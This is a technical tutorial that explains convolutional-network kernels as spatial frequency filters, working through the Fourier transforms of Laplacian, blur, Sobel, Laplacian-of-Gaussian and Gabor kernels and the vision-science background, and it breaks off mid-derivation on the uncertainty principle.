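# Convolutional networks as frequency filters on images

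## Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform of a convolution

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, whose main operation is convolution. A small array of weights, called the kernel, slides over the image, and at each position the network takes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath. Kunihiko Fukushima arranged such local detectors in layers in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and collaborators trained a network of this kind end to end to read handwritten ZIP codes. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recounts that convolutional networks later drove the breakthrough on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and are still used alongside newer vision transformers.

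Engineers were convolving images and sounds long before that, and they also describe the operation in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine, and a convolution multiplies each pattern by a fixed number. A kernel that multiplies fine stripes by almost zero blurs the picture, while one that does the same to coarse stripes leaves mainly edges and texture. In this sense every kernel in a network is a frequency filter, whether a person designed it or training produced it, and a short sum over its weights shows which patterns it passes to the next layer. This calculation relies on assumptions that hold in only some parts of a working classifier.

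### Gratings and spatial frequency

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. In the 8-bit format that Birchfield (2026) describes in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 0 is black and 255 is white. For work with frequencies it is easier to count from mid-grey, so that light pixels are positive and dark pixels negative. Write $X(x,y)$ for the brightness in column $x$ and row $y$. A grating is an image whose brightness varies as a sinusoid in one direction, for instance

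$$X(x,y)=A\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi).$$

The amplitude $A$ is how far the brightness swings to either side of its mean. The phase $\varphi$ sets the position of the stripes, so changing it slides the whole pattern sideways. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, which is one divided by the period.

A grating with a period of 8 pixels, amplitude 1 and phase 0 looks like soft vertical stripes. Each row repeats the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, so the frequency is 1/8, or 0.125 cycles per pixel. With a period of 2 pixels, each row alternates between 1 and −1, which produces alternating light and dark columns and a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel. Across an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, the first grating completes 28 cycles and the second 112. Resizing an image changes a pattern's frequency in cycles per pixel but not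 in cycles per image. For example, a fence with 28 palings across the image has 28 cycles per image at any resolution, but enlarging the image from 224 to 448 pixels wide lowers the fence's frequency from 0.125 to 0.0625 cycles per pixel. A kernel covers a fixed number of pixels, so its response to a pattern depends on the frequency in cycles per pixel.

The finest grating that a row of pixels can represent has a period of 2 pixels. If a scene contains stripes at 7/8 of a cycle per pixel, the camera records the same values as it would for stripes at 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, because $\cos(2\pi\cdot 7x/8)$ equals $\cos(2\pi x/8)$ at whole-number positions. This false lower frequency is an example of aliasing, and the boundary at half a cycle per pixel is the Nyquist limit. Stripes exactly at the limit can also disappear from the record, since shifting the period-2 grating by a quarter of its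 period puts every pixel on a zero crossing.

Gratings can also run at an angle. With a horizontal frequency $f_x$ and a vertical frequency $f_y$, the pattern $\cos(2\pi(f_x x+f_y y)+\varphi)$ has stripes perpendicular to the direction $(f_x,f_y)$ and an overall frequency of $\sqrt{f_x^2+f_y^2}$. The Nyquist limit applies to each axis separately, so the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold is the checkerboard, with 0.5 cycles per pixel along each axis and about 0.71 cycles per pixel along the diagonal.

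### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each grating an image contains. For an image of $N\times N$ pixels it is

$$\hat X(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1}X(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}.$$

The whole numbers $u$ and $v$ count cycles per image, horizontally and vertically, so $u/N$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. The complex exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine together, since $e^{i\theta}=\cos\theta+i\sin\theta$. Each coefficient $\hat X(u,v)$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the amplitude of that wave in the image, up to a constant factor, and whose angle gives its phase. A second sum puts the image back together:

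$$X(x,y)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1}\hat X(u,v)\,e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}.$$

The Fourier transform preserves all the information in an image. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a change of basis that represents the same image in terms of waves instead of pixels. Although each complex coefficient consists of two real numbers, the $N^2$ coefficients hold no more information than the $N^2$ real brightnesses, because for a real image the coefficients at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ have the same magnitude and opposite phase. *Linear Space-Invariant (LSI) Systems* (2025), a chapter on the mathematics of imaging, gives the full count for one dimension.

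The same symmetry explains why a single grating appears in a spectrum as two points. A real cosine is half of one complex wave plus half of its mirror image. When Birchfield transformed a grating with 12 cycles across the image, the two bright points lay 12 steps from the centre on opposite sides. A white square on black produced a bright cross through the centre, because a sharp edge contains energy at every frequency in the direction perpendicular to it. Photographs contain many edges, so a filter that removes one band of frequencies changes every edge a little and seldom removes a whole object.

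### Convolution as multiplication

The convolution of an image $X$ with a kernel $K$ is

$$(X*K)(x,y)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}K(a,b)\,X(x-a,\,y-b),$$

where the offsets $a$ and $b$ run over the kernel, from −1 to 1 for a 3×3 kernel. The minus signs mean that the kernel is upside down and back to front as it slides. Deep-learning software leaves out this flip and computes $\sum K(a,b)X(x+a,y+b)$, which is properly a cross-correlation, though almost everyone in the field calls it convolution.

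To see what a convolution does to frequencies, put in a single complex wave, $E(x,y)=e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$:

$$(E*K)(x,y)=\sum_{a,b}K(a,b)\,e^{2\pi i(u(x-a)+v(y-b))/N}=e^{2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}\sum_{a,b}K(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/N}.$$

The factor in front of the last sum is the original wave. The sum does not depend on $x$ or $y$, so it is one number for the whole image, the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel, $\hat K(u,v)$. Convolution therefore multiplies the wave by $\hat K(u,v)$, which means the wave is an eigenvector of the convolution and $\hat K(u,v)$ is its eigenvalue.

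The rest follows from linearity. An image is a weighted sum of such waves, the convolution acts on each one separately, and so the output $Y=X*K$ has the transform

$$\hat Y(u,v)=\hat K(u,v)\,\hat X(u,v).$$

This is the convolution theorem, and $\hat K$ is the kernel's frequency response. For a real grating, the magnitude of $\hat K$ multiplies the amplitude and its angle shifts the phase. The response of a low-pass kernel is large mainly at low frequencies, that of a high-pass kernel mainly at high frequencies, and that of a bandpass kernel mainly in a range between. The Laplacian, a classical edge-finding kernel, is high-pass.

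A three-pixel average along a row has weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and frequency response $(1+2\cos 2\pi f)/3$. This can be checked by averaging a cosine around one of its peaks. At a period of 8 pixels, the response is 0.80, which matches the average of 0.71, 1 and 0.71. At a period of 2 pixels, it is −1/3, which matches the average of −1, 1 and −1. The filter therefore reduces the fine stripes to a third of their contrast and swaps light and dark, which is a phase shift of half a period.

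*Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) explains why sinusoids have this property and other patterns lack it, starting from shifts without assuming any waves. On a row of $n$ pixels joined at its ends, some patterns become a multiple $\lambda$ of themselves when every entry moves along by one place. Each entry of such a pattern is $\lambda$ times its neighbour, and $n$ shifts return the row to where it began, so $\lambda^n=1$. Exactly $n$ numbers satisfy that equation, and the patterns they generate are the $n$ complex waves. A convolution treats every position alike, so shifting and then convolving gives the same result as convolving and then shifting. A shift therefore multiplies the convolution of a wave $w$ by the same $\lambda$ as $w$ itself, which is possible only if the convolution is a multiple of $w$. This holds for any kernel weights, so neither a designer nor training can make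 a convolution turn one frequency into another.

Omitting the kernel flip, as neural networks do, is harmless because flipping a real kernel replaces its frequency response by the complex conjugate, which has the same magnitude and the opposite phase. For example, the weights −1/2, 0, 1/2, which compare a pixel's two neighbours, have the response $i\sin 2\pi f$ as a cross-correlation and $-i\sin 2\pi f$ as a convolution. In both cases the period-8 grating keeps 0.71 of its amplitude and the period-2 grating disappears, so only the sign of the output differs. The course notes *Convolutional Networks* add that the distinction can be ignored in practice because training sets the weights and can learn a kernel as easily as its mirror image.

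### What happens at the border

The derivation assumed that the image wraps around, so a kernel extending past the right edge picks up pixels from the left. With that assumption, the theorem is exact. Birchfield convolved a random 64×64 image with a 15×15 kernel in two ways, by sliding the kernel with wrap-around and by multiplying the transforms. The results differed by at most about $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error.

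Most networks pad the image with zeros instead. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives the wrap-around and zero-padded matrices for a row of four pixels and a kernel of three weights. They differ only in two opposite corners, where the wrap-around matrix has a weight and the zero-padded one has a zero. For a 3×3 kernel on a 224×224 image, only the outermost ring of output pixels can differ, which is 892 out of 50,176, or just under 2 percent. On a 7×7 grid, a common size in the last layers of a classifier, the ring is 24 pixels out of 49.

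Zero padding also has an exact Fourier description. If the image is placed in a larger frame of zeros, at least as wide as the image plus the kernel minus one pixel, the transform of the convolution is again the product of the transforms. But a grating that fills the original image now stops partway across the larger grid, so its energy spreads to neighbouring frequencies. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, assume wrap-around in their theory and regard it as a good approximation to zero padding. That seems right for a kernel early in a network, but it is less safe for a whole network. Kayhan (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that networks can exploit border effects to respond to absolute position, even far from the border, because units in modern networks draw on such large areas of the image.

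### The parts of a convolutional classifier

A colour image enters the network as three grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer turns them into a larger number of channels, often 64. Each output channel is a unit: it applies the same computation at every position, with one kernel for each input channel, and it adds up the results together with a constant, the bias. The frequency account carries over with little change. At each frequency, the output of unit $o$ is

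$$\hat Y_o(u,v)=\sum_c \hat K_{o,c}(u,v)\,\hat X_c(u,v),$$

apart from the bias, which affects only the mean. Channels mix, frequencies do not.

A nonlinear step follows the convolution, typically the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Further convolutional layers take the resulting channels as input. The grids shrink when a layer uses a stride of 2, computing its output only at every second position in each direction, or when a pooling step replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum. At the end, a classifier commonly averages each channel over all positions, and a final linear layer computes one weighted sum of these averages for each class. The class with the largest sum is the prediction.

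This architecture gives the learner an inductive bias, which is anything that makes it prefer some solutions to others that fit the training data equally well. A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input pixel, could imitate any convolution by repeating weights in the right places, but it would need far more of them. Mapping a 1000×1000 image to a grid of the same size takes $10^{12}$ weights, by the count in Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, while a single 3×3 kernel has nine. Applying the same random shuffle to the pixels of every training and test image destroys no information. A fully connected network does as well as before, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but a convolutional network does worse. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained a convolutional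 network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the ordinary images, but on the shuffled ones it learned more slowly and stayed consistently less accurate.

The bias can also be described in terms of frequency. Pinson and colleagues point out that a general weight matrix can take on any set of eigenvectors during training, while a convolutional layer's eigenvectors remain the Fourier waves throughout. Gradient descent can change only the layer's eigenvalues, which are its frequency response. A random shuffle spreads an image's variance about evenly over all frequencies above zero, so the shuffled digits lose the concentration at low frequencies that natural images have and a convolution can use.

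### Where the account is exact

An operation is linear if its response to a sum of images is the sum of its responses to each image. The convolution theorem applies only to operations that are linear and treat every position the same way. Several parts of a classifier lack one or the other of these properties.

| Operation | Linear | Effect on a grating |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with stride 1 | Yes | The same grating comes out, times a number |
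| Adding a bias | No, but it only adds a constant | The mean shifts; the grating stays as it was |
| Stride of 2 or more | Yes | A fine grating can come out as a coarser one, by aliasing |
| Average pooling | Yes | A blur, followed by the effect of the stride |
| ReLU | No | New frequencies (harmonics) can appear |
| Maximum pooling | No | The result depends on what else is in the image |
| Final linear layer | Yes | Each frequency in its input adds its own term to the class score |

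A first-layer kernel is applied directly to the photograph, so its frequency response describes exactly, except at the border, which spatial frequencies of the photograph reach the first ReLU. A tenth-layer kernel has an equally well-defined frequency response, but it applies to the ninth layer's output channels, which have been through nine rounds of rectification and perhaps several strides. A high frequency in those channels need not correspond to a high frequency in the photograph.

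## What the Laplacian and other hand-designed kernels pass and block

The kernels that engineers designed by hand for blurring images and finding edges are so small that their frequency responses take only a line or two of arithmetic. The formulas are shortest when $u$ and $v$ count radians per pixel instead of cycles per image. One cycle is $2\pi$ radians, so a grating with a period of 8 pixels has a frequency of $\pi/4$, and the Nyquist limit is $\pi$. The point $(\pi,0)$ stands for vertical stripes one pixel wide and $(\pi,\pi)$ for the checkerboard. In these units the frequency response of a kernel is

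$$\hat K(u,v)=\sum_{a,b}K(a,b)\,e^{-i(ua+vb)}.$$

In a symmetric kernel, two equal weights $w$ at offsets $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$ from the centre together contribute $2w\cos(ua+vb)$ to the response at frequency $(u,v)$. The response is therefore real, and the only phase shift the kernel can cause is to swap light and dark at frequencies where the response is negative.

### The Laplacian

The Laplacian of a smooth function is the sum of its second derivatives in the $x$ and $y$ directions. MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of an online textbook on computer vision, builds the usual pixel version from the weights 1, −2, 1, which approximate a second derivative along a row. Adding the same weights along the column gives the four-neighbour kernel $L_4$. Another common version, $L_8$, includes the diagonal neighbours:

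$$L_4=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad L_8=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-8&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $L_4$ the centre contributes −4, the left and right neighbours $2\cos u$, and the neighbours above and below $2\cos v$:

$$\hat L_4(u,v)=2\cos u+2\cos v-4.$$

A constant image has $u=v=0$ and gives 0. One-pixel stripes give −4, and the checkerboard gives −8, the largest magnitude. At low frequencies $\cos u$ is close to $1-u^2/2$, so the response is about $-(u^2+v^2)$, as for the continuous Laplacian. Halving the frequency of a coarse grating therefore cuts its output to about a quarter. A grating with a period of 8 pixels gives −0.59, about a seventh of the response to one-pixel stripes.

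The Laplacian kernel fully blocks only the mean brightness, but it nearly blocks the lowest frequencies too. In an image 224 pixels wide, the coarsest grating, with one cycle across the width, comes out at 0.0008 of its amplitude. This output is about 5,000 times weaker than that for one-pixel stripes of the same contrast, so rounding or a little noise can hide it.

Birchfield describes the Laplacian as a measure of how much a pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. The kernel sums the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel, which gives four times the difference between the neighbours' mean and the pixel. In a smooth region the mean nearly matches the pixel, so the output is close to zero. On a checkerboard of 1 and −1, every neighbour of a 1 is a −1, so the output there is $4(-1-1)=-8$.

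For the eight-neighbour kernel, the diagonal weights add $4\cos u\cos v$:

$$\hat L_8(u,v)=2\cos u+2\cos v+4\cos u\cos v-8.$$

The frequency response of the eight-neighbour Laplacian is largest in magnitude at $(\pi,0)$ and $(0,\pi)$, the frequencies of one-pixel stripes, where it equals −12. At $(\pi,\pi)$, the frequency of the checkerboard, it is −8. On the stripes, six of the eight neighbours have the opposite value from the centre, but on the checkerboard only four do, because the diagonal neighbours match the centre.

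Birchfield calls the eight-neighbour version more isotropic, meaning its response depends less on a grating's direction, but this is true only near the finest frequencies. Expanding both formulas one term further shows that, at low frequencies, the two kernels depart from a circular response by the same proportion. $L_4$ responds more strongly to diagonal gratings, and $L_8$ to horizontal and vertical ones. At a frequency of $\pi$, the stronger of these responses is 1.6 times the weaker for $L_4$ and 1.3 times for $L_8$.

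### Box, binomial and Gaussian blurs

The 3×3 box blur replaces each pixel with the plain average of the nine pixels around it. It is a three-pixel average along the row followed by another along the column, so its response is the product

$$\hat B(u,v)=\tfrac19(1+2\cos u)(1+2\cos v).$$

Each factor reaches zero at $2\pi/3$, a period of 3 pixels, because three neighbouring pixels then cover one full cycle and their values sum to zero. MIT's *Blur Filters*, from the same textbook, gives the repeating row 0.5, 0.5, −1 as an example of a pattern the box removes. At higher frequencies the factor is negative, which is why the one-pixel stripes seen earlier were reversed. The checkerboard is reversed once in each direction, so it keeps its original sign and a ninth of its contrast.

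A larger box has the same defect at more frequencies. In *Linear Image Processing and Filtering*, Girod (2013) works out the 5×5 case, in which each direction contributes a factor of $(1+2\cos u+2\cos 2u)/5$. This factor is zero at periods of 5 and 2.5 pixels, negative between them, and 1/5 at the Nyquist limit, so the box is only loosely low-pass.

These irregularities carry over to the eight-neighbour Laplacian, which equals nine times the difference between the box-blurred image and the original. At $(\pi,0)$ the box's response is −1/3, so the Laplacian's is $9(-1/3-1) = -12$, as found above.

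The binomial blur uses the weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 in each direction. Its response along a row is $(1+\cos u)/2$, which falls steadily from 1 for a constant image to 0 at the Nyquist limit. In MIT's demonstration on a photograph with checkerboard noise, the 3×3 binomial kernel removes all the noise, while the 3×3 box leaves some of it. Applying the binomial blur $n$ times raises its response to the power $n$, and the result approaches a Gaussian blur.

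A Gaussian blur weights pixels by $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. Its response is also a Gaussian,

$$\hat G(u,v)=e^{-\sigma^2(u^2+v^2)/2},$$

so a wider window in the image passes a narrower range of frequencies. The formula is exact for a continuous image and approximate on pixels. For $\sigma^2=1/2$, MIT samples the curve at five pixels, giving weights in the proportions 0.018, 0.368, 1, 0.368 and 0.018. These weights still pass 17 percent of the contrast of one-pixel stripes, where the binomial blur passes none.

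Designers also subtract an image's binomial blur from twice the original image, which gives the response $2-(1+\cos u)(1+\cos v)/4$. This kernel sharpens a photograph because it doubles the contrast of one-pixel stripes while keeping the brightness of a constant image the same.

### Sobel and other first derivatives

A first derivative compares the pixels on either side of a point. The Sobel kernel for vertical edges combines this comparison with a binomial blur along the edge:

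$$S=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row −1, 0, 1 has a response of magnitude $2|\sin u|$ and the column 1, 2, 1 has a response of $2+2\cos v$. Their product is

$$|\hat S(u,v)|=4\,|\sin u|\,(1+\cos v).$$

Across the edge, the Sobel kernel is bandpass. Its response is zero for a constant image, peaks at 8 for vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels, and returns to zero for one-pixel stripes. Along the edge it is low-pass, so it responds more strongly to long straight contours than to short fragments. At low frequencies the magnitude is about $8|u|$, eight times that of a true derivative. Lecture slides from the University of Washington note that the usual definition omits a factor of 1/8, which affects the gradient's value but not edge detection.

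The simplest derivative, the difference between two adjacent pixels, has a magnitude of $2|\sin(u/2)|$, which rises all the way to the Nyquist limit. In MIT's comparison of several such kernels, this difference preserves the finest detail, while Sobel tolerates noise best because it is bandpass.

### Are edge detectors high-frequency filters?

People often associate edges with high frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), for example, write in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that high spatial frequencies carry local information such as edges and the borders of objects, while low ones carry global structure and shape. This might suggest that edge detectors are high-frequency filters, an idea that can be tested with the kernels above.

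The low frequencies in a sharp edge are the strongest. A square wave that alternates between 1 and −1 is the sum of a sinusoid of the same period with amplitude $4/\pi$, another at three times the frequency with a third of that amplitude, another at five times the frequency with a fifth, and so on. For a single step on a pixel grid, the amplitude at frequency $u$, in radians per pixel, is proportional to $1/|\sin(u/2)|$. The component with a period of 32 pixels is therefore about ten times as strong as the one with a period of 2. Removing the high frequencies softens the transition but leaves it in the same place.

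In an image of vertical stripes or a vertical edge, all pixels in a column are equal, so the Laplacian $L_4$ reduces to the row 1, −2, 1. For an edge with brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the output is 1 just before the step, −1 just after it, and 0 elsewhere. For the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, the output alternates between 2 and −2. Along a linear ramp, each pixel equals the mean of its neighbours, so the output is zero.

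| Pattern with brightness from 0 to 1 | $L_4$ | $L_8$ | Sobel $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform area | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical step | ±1 | ±3 | 4 |
| Inside a ramp rising by 1/4 per pixel | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | ±2 | ±6 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | ±4 | ±4 | 0 |

The Laplacian is a high-pass filter, but its output is larger for fine texture than for an edge of the same contrast. Sobel is the better edge detector by this test, and it blocks the highest frequencies, so not every kernel used to find edges is a high-pass filter. Sobel also gives a clear output in the middle of a gradual transition, such as the blurred border of a shadow, where the Laplacian's output is zero.

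An edge also depends on how its component sinusoids line up, which a kernel's frequency response does not capture. In a square wave, all the component sinusoids cross zero together at each jump. Shifting each of them by a random amount turns the pattern into an irregular texture with the same power spectrum. Any convolution produces the same total output energy for both patterns, because it scales each sinusoid's amplitude by a factor that does not depend on how the sinusoids line up. Distinguishing the edge from the texture by output energy requires a nonlinear step before the energy is measured.

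### Smoothing first: the Laplacian of a Gaussian

The Laplacian responds most strongly to fine patterns, so it is sensitive to noise. Its response is weakest at low frequencies, where photographs have most of their contrast. Lecture slides from EPFL explain that differentiating multiplies each wave by its frequency and so amplifies noise. A second derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency squared. The squared weights of $L_4$ add up to 20, so if each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise in the output has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{20}$, or 0.89, while a step from 0 to 1 produces only ±1.

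A Gaussian blur before the Laplacian removes most of that noise. Since the order of convolutions does not matter, the two operations amount to a single kernel, the Laplacian of a Gaussian (LoG). With $\omega=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ for the overall frequency, the magnitude of its response is the product

$$|\hat H(\omega)|=\omega^2e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}.$$

The factor $\omega^2$ suppresses low frequencies and the Gaussian suppresses high ones, so the kernel is bandpass. The slope of its frequency response is $\omega(2-\sigma^2\omega^2)e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which is zero at the peak, $\omega=\sqrt2/\sigma$, or a period of about $4.4\sigma$ pixels. With $\sigma=2$ the kernel responds most strongly to gratings with a period near 9 pixels and blocks almost all of the signal from one-pixel stripes. A step from 0 to 1 now gives an output of at most 0.061, and the noise from the example above has an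 output standard deviation of 0.010. The edge response is therefore about six times the noise, whereas before the two were about equal.

In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), David Marr and Ellen Hildreth made this kernel the basis of a theory of vision. They argued that brightness changes in natural images occur over a wide range of scales and that no single filter suits them all. They therefore wanted a smoothing filter that limits the range of frequencies but draws only on nearby pixels, because the causes of brightness changes, such as creases, shadows and marks, are confined to one place. These requirements conflict, since a narrower range of frequencies requires a wider kernel. The Gaussian is the best compromise because it minimises the product of the spreads in space and frequency.

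Marr and Hildreth located edges by finding where the filter's output changes sign. At a smooth transition from dark to light, the first derivative peaks and the second derivative passes through zero. The position of this zero crossing does not depend on the edge's contrast. A second derivative taken in one direction would have to be aligned with each edge, but the Laplacian has no preferred direction, so one convolution works for edges of every orientation. Marr and Hildreth proved that the Laplacian finds the same zero crossings as the directional derivative as long as brightness varies linearly along the edge. Where the variation is strongly nonlinear, the Laplacian's zero crossing shifts to one side.

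They also tried filters that violate one of their two requirements. A filter with a sharp frequency cutoff has ripples in space, and it produced extra zero crossings beside strong edges, with no counterpart in the scene. A kernel with abrupt boundaries in space produced relatively few zero crossings because it averaged changes over too wide a range of scales.

Marr and Hildreth's full method compares filters of several sizes. If a zero crossing appears at the same position and orientation in neighbouring sizes, they attribute it to a single physical cause, such as the border of a surface. This comparison provides information about alignment across frequencies that a single frequency response lacks. Engineers have since stopped using zero crossings to find edges, and MIT describes them as not very reliable for this purpose. Engineers still use the Laplacian to build multiscale representations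 of images and to choose points to match between photographs.

A cheaper kernel does nearly the same job. The difference of Gaussians (DoG) subtracts a wide blur from a narrower one:

$$\hat D(\omega)=e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}-e^{-k^2\sigma^2\omega^2/2},\qquad k>1.$$

Subtracting one blur from the other cancels the lowest frequencies, which both pass. Both block the highest, so a middle band remains. The derivative of $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$ with respect to $\sigma$ is $-\sigma\omega^2e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which is $\sigma$ times the LoG's response. For $k$ close to 1, the difference between the blurs is therefore approximately a scaled LoG with its sign reversed.

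If the two blurs have nearly the same width, however, subtracting one from the other leaves almost no output. Marr and Hildreth recommended a width ratio of about 1.6, at which the largest response is 33 percent of the narrow blur's. At a ratio of 1.2, it would be 13 percent. At 1.6, the frequencies with at least half the peak response span 1.8 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.75 for the LoG. On a test image, Birchfield found a correlation of 0.967 between the outputs of the two kernels.

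### Building a Gabor filter

The LoG selects a band of frequencies but treats every orientation alike. A Gabor filter selects both. Its construction starts with a sinusoid at the desired frequency and multiplies it by a Gaussian window, which the *Tutorial on Gabor Filters* terms the carrier and the envelope. For vertical stripes of frequency $u_0$,

$$g(x,y)=e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(u_0x).$$

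The window alone is a blur, with a response centred on zero frequency. Multiplying it by a complex wave adds that wave's frequency to each of its own. Since the cosine combines two such waves, at $u_0$ and $-u_0$, the central hump splits into two copies:

$$\hat g(u,v)=\pi\sigma^2\left[e^{-\sigma^2((u-u_0)^2+v^2)/2}+e^{-\sigma^2((u+u_0)^2+v^2)/2}\right].$$

Replacing $x$ in the cosine with $x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ rotates the stripes, and the two humps rotate with them. The response falls to half its peak at a distance of $1.18/\sigma$ from the centre of a hump, so a wider window (larger $\sigma$) gives sharper frequency tuning but less precise position in the image.

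In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, Morita and Okuno (2026) placed Gabor filters in front of small image classifiers. One set has a wavelength of 5.66 pixels, $\sigma=2.201$, and four orientations 45 degrees apart. By the Gabor formula, each filter gives at least half its peak response to gratings at its preferred orientation with periods from about 4 to 11 pixels. At the preferred frequency, the response falls to half its peak when the grating is rotated 28 degrees from the preferred orientation.

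The response to uniform areas depends on the phase of the sinusoid. With a cosine, the weights do not quite sum to zero, because the tails of the two humps overlap at zero frequency. For the parameters above, the response to a constant image is about a tenth of the peak. A sine makes the kernel antisymmetric, so its weights cancel exactly. It responds strongly to edges, while the cosine kernel responds more to bars. Both kinds of kernel also appear in the first layer of trained networks.

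### Frequency channels in vision science

Vision scientists took up frequency analysis through experiments on when people can see a grating. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) served as their own subjects, displaying gratings on a cathode-ray tube and adjusting the contrast until the stripes were barely visible. They compared sinusoidal gratings with square-wave ones, which change abruptly between light and dark.

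If only the lowest component of a square wave matters at the threshold, people should detect it at a contrast $4/\pi$ (about 1.273) times lower than a sinusoid of the same frequency. For one subject, the measured ratio was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025, between 1 and 35 cycles per degree of visual angle. Near the threshold, the square wave looked just like the sinusoid, and subjects could tell them apart only at the contrast where the square wave's third harmonic, at three times the basic frequency, would have been visible by itself. At 8 cycles per degree, that contrast was about 40 times the threshold contrast. In a similar test with sawtooth gratings, which have a second harmonic, people noticed the difference at 0.99 times the contrast at which that harmonic reached its own threshold.

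Campbell and Robson proposed that the visual system has separate channels, each sensitive to a limited range of frequencies. If it had a single filter followed by a peak detector, the harmonics would have affected the threshold more than they did. Campbell and Robson could not determine the channels' width from their data, and they measured thresholds at a constant average brightness, which favours linear behaviour.

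The Fourier view competed with another account of the visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded from neurons they called simple cells, which each respond to bars or edges of a particular orientation at a particular place, and many researchers took these cells for feature detectors. Marr and Hildreth objected to the Fourier view because the channels are about 1.6 octaves wide, the corresponding cells respond only to a small area, and early vision is not fully linear. They also objected to the feature-detector view, arguing that the activity of a linear cell tuned to bars could not signal that a bar was present, because the cell would respond more to a bright edge than to a dim bar.

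Gabor filters describe both position and frequency. In 1946 the physicist Dennis Gabor showed that a sinusoid in a Gaussian window reaches the lower limit on the joint uncertainty of a signal's time and frequency. In 1985 John Daugman extended the result to images, where the limit applies jointly to two-dimensional position, spatial frequency and orientation. He also presented evidence that these filters describe the receptive fields of simple cells well. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark to which it responds. Birchfield credits this finding to Daugman and to earlier work by S. Marcelja, and considers it one reason Gabor filters became a standard tool in computer vision.

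Webster and De Valois (1985) pointed out that earlier experimenters had varied orientation only at a cell's preferred frequency, and frequency only at its preferred orientation. These measurements covered only two lines through the plane of frequencies, so they could have missed a strong response elsewhere. Physiologists later mapped the responses of simple cells in two dimensions and fitted a Gabor function to each map. The remaining errors were indistinguishable from random noise.

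## Small kernels, stacked layers, rectification and stride

Many image classifiers, including the ResNet family, rely almost entirely on 3×3 kernels, as *Frequency Regularization* (2025) points out. A kernel this small can favour low, middle or high frequencies, but it cannot pick out a narrow band. Stacked layers can be more selective, but a classifier also rectifies and subsamples between convolutions, and both steps can move a signal from one frequency to another.

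### Why a 3×3 kernel passes a broad band

A row of three weights $a$, $b$, $c$ has the frequency response

$$\hat K(u)=a\,e^{iu}+b+c\,e^{-iu}=e^{iu}(a+bz+cz^2),\qquad z=e^{-iu}.$$

The factor $e^{iu}$ has magnitude 1, so the strength of the response depends only on the quadratic in $z$. A quadratic has two roots, so three weights can block at most two frequencies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The binomial blur 1, 2, 1 has both zeros at the Nyquist limit, and the second derivative 1, −2, 1 has both at zero frequency. The first derivative −1, 0, 1 has one zero at zero frequency and one at the Nyquist limit. The box blur has its zeros at $2\pi/3$ and $-2\pi/3$, which belong to the same real grating.

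Away from its zeros, the response changes slowly, because $\cos u$ and $\sin u$ complete only one cycle over the whole range. The first derivative is a bandpass kernel, but it gives at least half its peak response to every grating with a period between 2.4 and 12 pixels. This band covers two thirds of the frequencies up to the Nyquist limit.

The nine weights of a 3×3 kernel determine its response at every frequency. *Consistent and scalable detection and comparison of spatial patterns* (2026) describes the usual way to compute the full response, which is to pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and take the Fourier transform. For a 224×224 image this yields 50,176 values, but they only interpolate smoothly between nine. *Frequency Regularization* therefore transforms the 3×3 kernel without padding. The resulting nine frequencies lie at three distances from the centre of the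 spectrum: the mean at the centre itself, gratings with a period of 3 pixels along one axis, and diagonal gratings with that period along both axes.

The underlying limit is the uncertainty principle. Let $\Delta x$ be the standard deviation of position under the squared kernel, and $\Delta u$ that of frequency under the squared response. For a continuous kernel,

$$\Delta x\,\Delta u\ge\tfrac12,$$

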